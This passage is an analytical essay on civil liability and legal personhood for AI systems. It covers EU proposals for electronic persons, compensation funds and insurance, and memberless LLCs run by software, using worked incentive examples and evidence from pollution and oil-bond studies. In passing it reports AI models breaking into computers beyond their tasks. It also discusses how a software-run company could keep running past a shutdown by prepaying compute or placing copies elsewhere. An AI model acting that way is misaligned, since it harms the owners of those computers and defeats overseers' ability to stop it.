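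TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives some of the signatories' reasons. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because people represent and direct a company. Gizmodo reported that critics also worried manufacturers would escape liability. The argument about robots' limited abilities is weaker now that AI models have broken into companies' systems by themselves, but the worry about manufacturers does not depend on how capable the systems are.

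The Commission had meanwhile set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), advised that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and companies could be made liable for the harm. Damages are paid from the liable party's assets, so victims could recover nothing from an electronic person that had none. If someone gave it assets, those assets would amount to a cap on liability. Once they ran out, victims would try to sue the people behind the system, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil".

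The panel illustrated this with a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. If victims receive less from the car's assets than they would under existing law, they are worse off. If they receive the same amount, making the car a legal person is "a mere formality". The example leaves out that victims might receive more than they do today, because nobody would have to prove fault.

The panel preferred to change the rules for people and companies. For risky technology in public places, it recommended strict liability for whoever has most control over the risk, who could be the company that keeps updating the software. It also wanted manufacturers to make their systems record what they do. If the records were missing, a court would presume the facts that the victim had needed the records to prove.

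Parliament then dropped the idea. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, describes legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary. Parliament reasoned that the harm they do is nearly always the result of "someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", and that the law could make those people liable. It asked instead for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI systems. A month later, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that Parliament was wrong about this, but the Commission never took up electronic personality.

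### Arguments for an AI defendant

Novelli (2022), *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, makes the fullest case for legal personhood for AI systems as a way of allocating the costs of accidents. The paper starts from AI systems that learn as they operate and do things nobody intended. One example is a software agent that trades used cars and teaches itself an unfair sales practice such as bait advertising. If its maker and its user were both careful, a cheated buyer cannot win a negligence claim against either.

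Strict liability for the manufacturer would help the buyer, but Novelli objects to relying on it everywhere. It puts the whole cost on one company, which may discourage production, and the victim still has to trace the harm through a chain of programmers, data suppliers and component makers. If the agent were liable and had its own assets, the buyer would have one obvious defendant and would not need to prove whose fault the loss was.

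Everyone involved in developing, producing, supplying and using the system would contribute the assets. Some agents might add to them by trading or investing. Novelli would require each agent to be registered, so that people dealing with it knew the value of its assets. Novelli would also require certificates stating properties such as its autonomy and error rate, which insurers could use to set premiums.

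Novelli would keep developers and users liable for their own negligence, so that the AI system does not take the blame for human mistakes. The AI system would be an additional defendant in those cases. But somebody may have to show whether the machine alone or a human error caused the accident, which Novelli admits may be hard. Victims would then face much of the old problem of proof before they were paid. A fund could avoid this by paying victims first and leaving the argument about fault for later.

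Diana Mocanu, a legal researcher at the University of Helsinki, supports a narrower version in which sufficiently capable AI systems could make binding transactions with assets assigned to them, and would be liable up to the value of those assets. This resembles the Roman *peculium*, the trading fund that a master gave to an enslaved person. Mocanu would add certification against technical standards and possibly compulsory insurance.

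Her proposal builds on work by Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor, who considered limiting the liability of a system's owners and users to the money they had committed to it. If lawmakers extended that limit to developers, the system would become a replacing defendant. The standards it had to meet would then have to provide much of the safety incentive that liability provides now.

### Could developers hide behind it?

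Bryson, Diamantis and Grant replied to Parliament's 2017 resolution within months, in *Of, For, and By the People*. They concluded that electronic persons would be too hard to hold accountable for violating other people's rights, and that this outweighed any moral interest the status might protect. They mainly feared that people would use electronic persons to escape their own liability.

Company law has the same problem, and courts sometimes deal with it by piercing the veil. Bryson and colleagues pointed out that an autonomous AI system might have no identifiable owners to pursue. Novelli answers that legal personhood would make the relations among the people who supply and use a system more transparent, so courts could pierce the veil there too. But victims would still need a second lawsuit with an uncertain result, and the AI defendant was meant to spare them that kind of lawsuit.

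In 2026 Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist among the three, restated the case more broadly in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She argues that nobody can build an artefact that is the peer of a human being, and that anything a company can manufacture and quickly copy would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital".

A developer could reduce what victims can recover by registering copies of its AI system as separate electronic persons. If it divided $100m equally among a hundred copies, victims of any one copy could recover only $1m. Novelli leaves open whether the assets should belong to the system as a whole or to each service it provides, and a legislature would have to decide that before the size of the fund would be meaningful.

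Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, objects to the common assumption that AI systems should gain more legal rights and duties as they become more autonomous. *Examining Batenka’s [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models* quotes her view that this would shield developers from liability for the acts of their most autonomous systems. Banteka would instead give AI systems less legal personhood as they become more autonomous.

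The essay compares an AI model that tells a user how to disable a power grid with a later model that disables the grid by itself. On the ordinary scale, the developer is liable for the advice but not for the attack, and Banteka's scale reverses this. Her scale puts the safety incentive where the danger is greater, but it is not obvious why the developer should be excused for the advice. A legislature could keep the developer liable for both.

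Another question in the essay is who would pay if the developer were bankrupt or unknown, or had permanently lost control of the system. Banteka's scale doesn't identify a payer in these cases. Compensation could come from money set aside before the accident, at least if somebody had registered the system.

Novelli concedes that there is a "fairly well-founded" objection that if many parties share the cost of accidents, the manufacturer best placed to prevent them gains less by doing so. He replies that the car industry has kept improving safety because buyers want safe cars and the law requires certified safety equipment. But car buyers are partly protecting themselves, whereas a company that hires an AI agent has less reason to pay extra to protect strangers whose computers the agent might damage. Certification would help, though regulators could require it without creating electronic persons.

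### Recent proposals for limited personhood

Newer proposals usually try to keep a human or a company responsible. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) proposes giving AI systems limited legal recognition in some high-risk fields while leaving ultimate liability with people. Baeyaert warns that developers might otherwise shift the blame to their systems and spend less on design, testing and oversight.

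*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI system act through an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a holding company that is under human control and bears ultimate liability. A pilot using EU limited companies is in preparation. The holding company could pay victims only as much as it owns. If a developer set up a holding company whose sole asset was the operating company, victims would gain almost nothing from the second layer.

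Brensing discusses two other designs, which differ in how they arrange assets. Hadfield and Koh suggested in 2025 that AI agents might be sued in their own names if they had assets that a court could seize. Okuno and Okuno, in the same year, proposed dividing a company that runs an AI model into legally separate units, one for each use. Each unit would have its own assets and debts, so victims of one use could not claim the money set aside for another. This makes business planning easier, but the more units there are, the less money each has to pay claims.

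As with an ordinary company, none of these structures releases a developer from liability for its own negligence unless a legislature says so.

### Replacing the developer or adding a defendant

In the worked example, a developer whose system might do $1,000m of harm takes medium care if it expects to pay between $500m and $800m for an accident. It takes high care above that range and low care below it. The example assumes a 60% chance that the developer would have to pay under existing law, so it expects to pay $600m and takes medium care, which leaves a 2% risk of an accident.

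Now suppose a statute releases the developer and makes the AI system liable instead, with a $100m fund that the developer provides. The developer gets back whatever is left when it retires the system. It can lose no more than $100m, so its expected cost is $4m with low care, $12m with medium care and $19m with high care. It chooses low care, which doubles the risk of an accident to 4%. Victims are certain to be paid, but only for a tenth of their losses.

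The result can reverse if the AI system is an additional defendant. Suppose the developer provides a $600m fund that pays without proof of fault, and victims can still sue the developer for the remaining $400m with a 60% chance of winning. The developer then expects to pay $840m ($600m plus 60% of $400m). Medium care would cost it $26.8m and high care $26.4m, so it chooses high care.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected payment | Share of losses victims recover on average | Developer's choice |
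|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | $600m | 60% | Medium care |
| AI system added, no fund | $600m | 60% | Medium care |
| AI system replaces developer, no fund | $0 | None | Low care |
| AI system replaces developer, $100m fund | $100m | 10% | Low care |
| AI system added, $600m fund | $840m | 84% | High care |

The two rows without a fund show the effect of the capacity to be sued on its own. Letting victims sue an AI system that has no money, in addition to the developer, doesn't change the developer's incentives, because victims still have to sue the developer to get compensation. The developer faces no threat of damages if victims can sue only the AI system.

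Letting people sue the AI system instead of the developer would not necessarily reduce the developer's care. If the system's fund were more than $500m, the developer would take at least medium care, as it does now, and if the fund were more than $800m, it would take high care. If people could sue the system as well as the developer, a fund of more than $500m would be enough for high care. With a fund of *F* million dollars, the developer would expect to pay *F* + 0.6(1,000 − *F*) million dollars, which is more than $800m when *F* is above 500.

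The arrangements also affect which systems developers release. Consider again a system worth $25m to its developer and nothing to anybody else. It should not be released if, even with the best precautions, it would cost society $28m in care and expected harm. Under existing law the developer would release it, because the developer's total cost is only $22m. The $100m replacing defendant lowers that cost to $4m, while the additional defendant raises it to $26.4m, which is more than the system is worth to the developer and so keeps it off the market.

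The same figures illustrate Banteka's objection to the ordinary scale. If an AI system qualified as a replacing defendant only once it was autonomous enough, reaching that level of autonomy would save its developer $18m. Some developers would probably make their systems more autonomous for that reason alone.

### Who pays into the fund

The $840m figure assumes that the developer fills the whole fund and loses the money if there is an accident. Parliament's and Novelli's proposals do not guarantee either.

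Novelli also wants users and suppliers to contribute to the fund. If users and suppliers provided half of the $600m, the developer would have $300m at stake in the fund and could expect to pay another $240m in court. That total, $540m, is less than it expects to pay under existing law. The developer would keep taking high care only if its own share were more than $560m of the $600m.

The single fee that Parliament mentioned would weaken the incentive further. Once a developer has paid a nonrefundable fee, an accident costs it nothing more through the fund. Only the $240m from later lawsuits would influence its care, so it would choose low care, although victims would receive as much as before.

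One fund for all robots has a similar effect. Suppose ten developers share the $600m fund and refill it equally after each accident. A developer that causes an accident pays $60m through the fund plus the $240m, and the other nine pay the remaining $540m, so the developer takes low care.

Lawmakers could correct this by letting the fund reclaim its payments from a developer whose negligence it can prove. If the fund had a 60% chance of proving it, the developer who had paid a single fee would again face an expected payment of $600m. Lawmakers could also charge developers according to their safety records, which would make the fund work more like insurance.

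Large funds are also expensive. If a developer could earn five percentage points more by investing $600m in its business than by keeping it in the fund, locking the money away costs it $30m a year, which is more than the $18m that high care costs. This expense would not change the care the developer takes with a system it has released, but it might stop the developer from releasing useful systems. Smaller developers might be unable to raise the money.

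The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted a compensation fund for a narrower purpose, mainly to pay victims of unidentified or uninsured technology, like the funds that European countries keep for accidents with uninsured drivers. Such a fund pays people who would otherwise get nothing, but it does little to deter developers because nobody knows which of them to charge.

### Compulsory insurance

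Insurance spreads the cost of a rare accident over many developers and many years, so nobody has to set aside $600m. Whether it also encourages care depends on how the insurer sets premiums.

Suppose the AI system must have insurance for the full $1,000m, and the developer buys a policy that pays victims without proof of fault. The insurer might inspect the developer's precautions and charge a premium equal to the harm it expects, or it might charge every developer $40m.

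| Care | Cost of care | Premium that tracks care | Total cost | Flat premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $40m | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Medium | $10m | $20m | $30m | $40m | $50m |
| High | $18m | $10m | $28m | $40m | $58m |

If the premium depends on how much care the developer takes, the developer faces the same costs as society and takes high care. If the premium is flat, the developer gains nothing from spending on safety, so it takes low care. Victims receive full compensation in both cases, so a law can guarantee compensation and still leave people more likely to be hurt.

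Insurers have difficulty setting premiums that reflect how careful a policyholder is when the technology is new. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted that they may have too little experience of a risk to price it. If they refuse to cover it, compulsory insurance in practice bans the technology. In the 2020 resolution, the European Parliament warned that the market might offer one-size-fits-all policies at very high premiums, and that operators would then look for the cheapest cover instead of the best. Parliament wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better data, and it rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance coverage.

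Novelli's certificates could help here if they measured something that predicts accidents. An error rate on ordinary tasks may be a poor predictor of whether a system will break into a stranger's computers. Insurers would probably also want reports of near misses and the right to inspect training and testing.

An insurer that cannot observe care can still encourage it by making the developer bear part of each loss. In the example, however, that part would have to be more than $800m to produce high care, which would leave less than $200m of the $1,000m loss insured. Insurers could also reclaim payments from the party at fault, as the Expert Group suggested. A 60% chance of having to repay the whole $1,000m would move a developer with a flat premium from low care to medium.

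Insurers may not have enough money to cover the worst accidents. The Expert Group pointed to American nuclear power, where government and industry both provide insurance, as a possible model.

### A fund without an electronic person

Parliament's 2017 list of options included insurance, a fund and a register, none of which depended on electronic personality. A legislature could require the developer in the example to provide the same $600m, have the fund pay victims without proof of fault, and leave the developer liable for the rest. The developer would again expect to pay $840m and would take high care, even though the AI system would have no legal capacity. Baeyaert argues more generally that lawmakers can assign liability for AI systems without making them persons.

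The capacity to be sued therefore adds little to safety by itself. The fund gives victims something to collect, and the developer's remaining liability gives it a reason to prevent losses larger than the fund. Legal personality might still simplify lawsuits. Victims could sue a registered system whose developer had disappeared, and a court could treat the system's assets as separate from those of a bankrupt owner. But a trust or an insurance policy can also protect money from an owner's creditors, and many countries already let accident victims claim directly from a car's insurer.

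Novelli comes close to accepting this. He writes that if AI systems with their own assets and the power to act unsupervised proved dangerous, compulsory insurance might be preferable to legal personhood, because it spreads costs in a similar way without giving the systems so much power.

The law can make an AI system liable without protecting it from inspection or shutdown, because the system's assets can be used to compensate victims after it stops running. Registration could even make AI systems easier to control. Novelli suggests giving each registered system a digital signature for its legal acts, which the authorities could invalidate if the system had changed too much since its certification. This would stop the system from making valid contracts, but not from doing things that need no signature, such as breaking into a computer.

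## Owning property through a company with no human members

An electronic person would have needed a new law, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software in the United States can already get nearly the same capacities through ordinary company law. A founder sets up a limited liability company, binds it to follow a program's decisions, and leaves, so no human remains in the company to overrule the program. All the property belongs to the company, including the money, the computers and the program itself.

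### Bayern's four steps

Bayern first proposed this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), after the digital currency Bitcoin had made it possible for software to hold and spend money without a bank. A later essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019), sets out the method:

1. The founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an LLC's owner.
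2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. It commits the company to act as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can still buy, sell, sue and be sued. Bayern expects courts to enforce the software's decisions because the operating agreement makes them binding. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) compares this arrangement with businesses that already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and nobody fully understands.

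The software does not have to be intelligent. In one of Bayern's examples, it runs a chain of vending machines and pays people in Bitcoin to install and restock them. But it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

### Would courts accept a company without members?

Lawyers dispute the fourth step. More than twenty states base their LLC law on the same model statute, under which a company dissolves after 90 days without members. New York allows 180 days, or whatever period the operating agreement sets. Bayern argues that the 90-day limit is also a default rule, which a founder can remove in the operating agreement.

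Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disagreed in a series of blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer reasons that a company without members is no longer an LLC. He also expects courts to reject the result as absurd, even if the wording allows it.

Bayern replies that the same New York statute expressly lets an LLC continue for a time without members, and that Virginia lets people form one with no members. But such provisions mostly serve "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge could easily conclude that the legislature did not mean to allow a company that would never have members again.

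Bayern has other versions that avoid the rule about memberless companies. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both, so each company would always have one member. Or the founder could pay a thousand strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 to approve any change, and pay twenty to promise to vote no.

Courts might also find it awkward to intervene late. Bayern imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000 and owns it for eight months before the neighbours find out and sue. If a court then dissolved the company, it would be unclear who should get the house. A dissolved LLC also continues to exist, and can sue and defend lawsuits, while somebody settles its affairs.

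Only one state would have to accept a company with no human members. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts settle questions about who governs a company under the law of the state where it registered. A company valid in Virginia can therefore do business in Ohio even if Ohio would not have registered it.

### LoPucki's warning about competing states

That rule is central to *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), which argues that governments will be unable to keep software from controlling companies. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, points out that states collect fees and taxes from the companies they register. In the mid-2000s these supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that banned AI ownership or directorship, as an Ohio bill would, might lose registrations to other states.

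LoPucki doubts Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs but accepts the version with two companies. To test how closely Delaware checks what it registers, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document stated that it had no board of directors and that an LLC managed it. Delaware registered it, accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed it as in good standing in August 2017. The test is good evidence about Delaware's registry, but no court ruled on the arrangement, and a human was behind it throughout.

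LoPucki argues that companies controlled by software would be harder to deter than those controlled by people. A human controller can go to prison or lose friends, while the software can lose only the company's resources. It can also copy itself into a new company for as little as seventy dollars. If copies ran companies in three jurisdictions, seizing one company's assets would not affect the other two.

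Bayern argues that software can already do almost anything an LLC can if one willing human owns the company. LoPucki replies that even an unscrupulous human owner would refuse to do some things, and that the authorities could punish that owner.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the threat of damages can deter an AI system that controls a company, because paying them would use up money and computing power the system needs for almost any goal. Even if they are right, the threat makes the system more careful but not its developer. It is also a weak deterrent when an accident would cost far more than the company owns.

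LoPucki lists escape from liability among the reasons someone might found such a company. A founder could tell the software to maximize profits and let it choose the methods. If the software committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. Victims could still sue the founder for negligence, which does not require intent, but they would have to find the founder first.

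Finding the founder can be difficult. LoPucki reports that when J.C. Sharman and colleagues asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up anonymous companies, 22% of the firms required no identity documents. LoPucki thought a federal bill on disclosing company owners was unlikely to pass. Congress enacted a version, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, and its reporting requirements took effect in 2024. But Arbel and colleagues note that companies formed in the United States are now exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government.

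### Code-run companies and AI agents with bank accounts

Several states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses run by code, as Reyes (2021) discusses in the *Washington Law Review*. Vermont lets an LLC use a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, for all or part of its governance. Wyoming went further in 2021 with a law that lets a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as an LLC and leave its management to code. A DAO's rules run as code on a blockchain, and its participants usually vote with digital tokens. Tennessee and Utah have also passed DAO laws.

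These statutes show that legislatures will let code manage a company. They do not settle whether a company can exist without members, because a DAO normally has token holders who can vote to change its rules. Wyoming's 2021 law also required that any code managing a DAO be modifiable.

In 2026 several businesses announced that AI agents had begun to form companies. The best-known case is Manfred, an agent built by ClawBank, which sells financial services for AI agents. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred obtained a federal tax number, opened an insured bank account in an LLC's name, and set up a wallet for more than 30 digital assets. JBizNews reports that the company is registered in Ohio and that Manfred published a manifesto promising that "a company will have to work for you".

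Most of this comes from ClawBank's own announcements. Manfred may well have completed the forms, but doing so does not make an agent the company's owner. The bank account required customer identification under anti-money-laundering law, and Griffin (2026) notes that a human developer is behind ClawBank. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" involved.

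Meow, a financial technology company, launched a similar service on 28 May. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) promised each agent its own LLC, bank account and card. Three weeks later, *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) recommended this arrangement for every agent in commercial use and estimated that it takes fifteen minutes to set up. Both articles advertise Meow's product. Crawford's describes an agent that guides a human operator through the process and issues a card to the founder.

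None of these accounts describes a company that no person or other company owns. More immediately, companies have become quick and cheap to form. A business with fifty agents could put each in its own LLC. Someone harmed by one agent could then collect only from that agent's LLC, unless they won a claim against the business itself.

### Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering a special form of company for AI agents. In July 2025 its legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a supervised trial (Delaware News, 2025). A year later, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) described the resulting proposal for an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would direct the company, which could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued.

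Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC would always have one member, a person or another company, who must keep it adequately funded. The AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is part of a test. A committee would decide which companies could join. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme would end after 30 months.

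John Nay, one of the article's two authors, is chief executive of Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership with the state. The article argues that AI-run companies will go offshore if the United States doesn't give them a legal home. This is the kind of competition LoPucki warned about, although the proposed controls are stricter than he predicted. The controls are not yet in force, and Jenkins (2026) expected the legislation to reach Delaware's General Assembly in 2027.

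### The developer as owner, licensor or stranger

Suppose a company run by an AI system holds $20m, and the system causes the $1,000m accident in the worked example. How much the developer can lose depends on its connection to the company.

A developer that owns the company loses the $20m. If it can lose nothing else, low care costs it $0.8m, medium care $10.4m and high care $18.2m, so it takes low care. Owning the company also reduces the cost of its cheapest option from $22m to $0.8m, so it will release any system worth more than $0.8m, including a $5m system that it would otherwise have kept back.

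Limited liability protects the developer only from claims against it as owner. If the company fails to pay a supplier, the debt is the company's alone. The same is true if a statute makes the operator of an AI system strictly liable and the company is the operator. In both cases, the developer would owe the money if it ran the system itself, and using a separate company lets it avoid paying anything above $20m.

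The outcome is different if the developer's own design was careless. Suppose its tests showed the model breaking into computers outside its task, and the developer released the model without fixing the fault. A victim of a later break-in could sue the developer for that decision, whether or not the developer owned the company. If victims had a 60% chance of recovering the $980m that the company could not pay, the developer would expect to lose $608m in total. That is close to the $600m baseline, so the developer would take medium care again.

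A developer that only licenses its model to the company does not lose the $20m, and victims cannot pierce the veil to make it pay, because that remedy applies only to owners. Victims can still sue the developer over careless design, so it expects to pay $588m and takes medium care. They might also sue under product liability, since the developer supplied the model commercially. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, wants courts and legislators to confirm that product liability applies to AI systems, partly because personhood might otherwise insulate AI companies from liability.

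Licensing also explains why a business might want a memberless company. A founder who withdraws gives up the profits, which makes Bayern's arrangement unattractive to most developers. But a founder could keep the rights to the model, license it to the company, and set a fee that takes most of the company's income. Victims would then be suing a company with little money and no owner. Creditors can sometimes recover payments that a company made to keep money from them, but a fee at the market rate would be hard to challenge.

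Some developers would have no relationship with the company. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and put the model in charge of an LLC. Victims could argue that publishing the weights was careless. The developer would answer that the LLC's founder had retrained the model or removed its safeguards. California's AB 316 would not prevent that argument, since it still lets defendants blame other people. If victims' chance of winning fell to 30%, the developer would expect to pay $294m and would take low care.

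| Developer's position | Expected payment | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, liable only through the company | $20m at most | Low care |
| Owner, also liable for careless design | $608m | Medium care |
| Licensor, liable for careless design | $588m | Medium care |
| Stranger, with a 30% chance of liability | $294m | Low care |

The wording of a statute could move an owner from the second row to the first. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC's member would be shielded from its debts unless the member failed to fund it properly or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. If the shield covers only debts the member would owe as owner, a developer that is the member could still be sued for careless design. If a court read the exceptions as a complete list of when a member can be liable, a merely careless developer would lose only the capital it had put in. The required capital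 would then have to exceed $500m for the developer to take even medium care.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns against letting developers build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it. He accepts that companies could be useful for AI systems if any limit on liability is transparent and follows ordinary company law. Jenkins reports that another commentator, Ann Lipton, questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. A bill could settle this by stating that the liability shield does not cover a member's own negligence in designing, testing or releasing the system.

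### Freezing the money and stopping the software

Anthropic could stop and rerun its models after the 2026 break-ins because they were its property. A founder gives up that power in Bayern's third step. After transferring the software to the company and withdrawing, the founder has no more right to change it than any other outsider, and might break computer misuse law by trying. A founder who instead remains the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time. Bayern sees this as a weakness because the software's independence then depends on the founder's cooperation, but it is an advantage for oversight.

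Outsiders keep some control over the money. A court can order a bank to freeze the company's account, or appoint a receiver to take charge of its property. A court cannot move cryptocurrency if only the software has the secret key needed to make payments, but it can still give orders to exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars. An agent like Manfred, which is supposed to move money between a wallet and a bank account, would depend on such exchanges.

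Dissolving the company would not stop the AI system, and Bayern notes that software could even manage the winding-up. To switch the system off, somebody has to stop the computers it runs on. That could be the cloud provider, or the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers and the licence allows the developer to cut off access.

When a person pays for an AI system's computing, the system stops if that person loses interest or runs out of money. A system that earns enough to cover its own computing costs could continue for years without anyone deciding that it should. Freezing its money would eventually stop it because, as Arbel and colleagues observe, an AI system cannot run without computing power. But it might have paid for months in advance or placed copies with other providers.

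The company's legal rights could cause further delay. American companies have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and can contest a seizure in court. Companies run by people have the same rights, but their managers can agree to shut down a dangerous machine while the case continues. An operating agreement that binds the company to follow the software leaves nobody with the authority to agree to a shutdown.

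Arbel and colleagues would require companies run by AI systems to have human owners whose names are public. Each company would also need a digital certificate for its acts to be legally valid. Investigators could use a public register to find the owner, but the owner would also need the technical means to stop the system. As a condition of entry to its trial, Delaware could require each AIC's member to hold the passwords to the company's computing accounts and to shut the system down when officials suspend the company.

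## What happened to safety when companies and shipowners could cap their losses

No AI system has owned property or paid damages in its own name, so nobody can directly measure how either capacity would change developers' spending on safety. The nearest evidence comes from older industries where a change in the law altered how much owners could lose after an accident. Economists have studied the effects of such changes on polluting factories and small oil producers. Shipping is also relevant because claimants can sue a ship itself and its owner can ask a court to cap the damages.

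### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

Superfund, a 1980 American law, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after a site has closed. The average clean-up costs about $43m, and a large one can bankrupt the company responsible. If that company is a subsidiary, the government may try to recover the remaining cost from its parent company.

Until 1998, a parent company's liability for clean-up costs at a subsidiary's plant depended on where the plant was. In some regions, federal appeals courts made a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In others, courts made a parent pay only if they could pierce the corporate veil, which usually requires fraud or some other abuse of the company form. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Since then, a parent has owed clean-up costs only if a court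 pierces the veil or the parent itself ran the polluting plant. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budgets is not enough.

The ruling gave parent companies more protection in some regions and changed little in the rest, where courts already used the narrow test. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the ruling's effect. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different regions.

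In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Superfund deals mainly with ground pollution, and Akey and Appel found no clear change in emissions into air or water. They also found no increase at plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not have affected. A regional boom or a change in local attitudes would probably have raised emissions at those plants too.

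Emissions could have risen because the plants produced more, or because they spent less on preventing pollution. Output and employment barely changed, but plants became at least 15% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, such as by replacing leaking equipment. Cheaper measures such as better record-keeping continued as before. This fits Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem.

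The increase came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, as one would expect, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once insolvency cost them less.

The study is limited because it measures emissions that plants reported themselves, not accidents or illness. About 85% of the reports on individual chemicals showed no ground emissions, and the economists used a logarithmic scale, so their percentage is more reliable for the direction of the change than for the number of extra pounds. Plants in the affected regions had also been doing more to prevent pollution than the comparison plants before the ruling, so the two groups already differed.

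The effects of the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision support the same conclusion. The ruling made it harder for companies to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left their creditors with more of the cost. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then began charging the affected companies more, and that companies close to bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question polluted less.

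*Bestfoods* is the closest precedent for a developer that puts an AI system in a separate company. Pollution still rose even though parent companies remained liable for plants they ran themselves, much as a developer would remain liable for its own negligence. The ruling also gave parents a reason to stay out of running their subsidiaries' plants, since a parent whose own staff run a plant risks liability for its pollution. A similar rule for AI could make a developer liable for a system it monitors and corrects, and protect it if it does not.

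### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Texas tried to solve the opposite problem, that many of its oil and gas producers had too little money to fear a lawsuit. Four fifths of them earned less than about $1.05m a year. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed for violations of oil and gas rules, most often because the company had gone out of business and had no assets. Some companies also left behind orphan wells, which have not been sealed with cement and can leak into groundwater.

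A law passed in June 2001 required every producer to post a bond. Producers could deposit their own money, but nearly all bought a bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer failed and left pollution or unsealed wells. The insurer could then seek repayment from the producer. The required bond was at most $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells and at most $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

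The bond was cheap for producers that insurers trusted. In *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, Boomhower (2015) estimates that a low-risk producer with five wells might have paid $330 a year, while one with weak finances or a poor safety record might have paid $2,475 and had to provide collateral.

Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the state had assigned the renewal dates long before. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) therefore compares producers that had to renew just before the rule took effect in March 2002 with those that had to renew just after. The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry by five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. Figures in the paper's appendix show that nearly all the additional firms that left were small.

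| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the rule's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

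Safety improved after the rule took effect. The number of unsealed wells abandoned by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month in total to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by just under a quarter. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of working rigs.

The estimate for blowouts is the least certain. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual companies, so the estimate compares the whole state before and after the law. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%. The estimates for blowouts and violations also treat the law as starting in June 2001, when it passed, although no producer needed a bond until the following March. Producers may have prepared early, but something else could have changed in those months.

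The improvement had two causes. Some small producers became more careful, and those with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Insurers can cause such exits just by charging higher premiums to companies with bad records or little money, if some of those companies can't afford them. They don't need to monitor how carefully each customer works.

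### Small companies in hazardous industries

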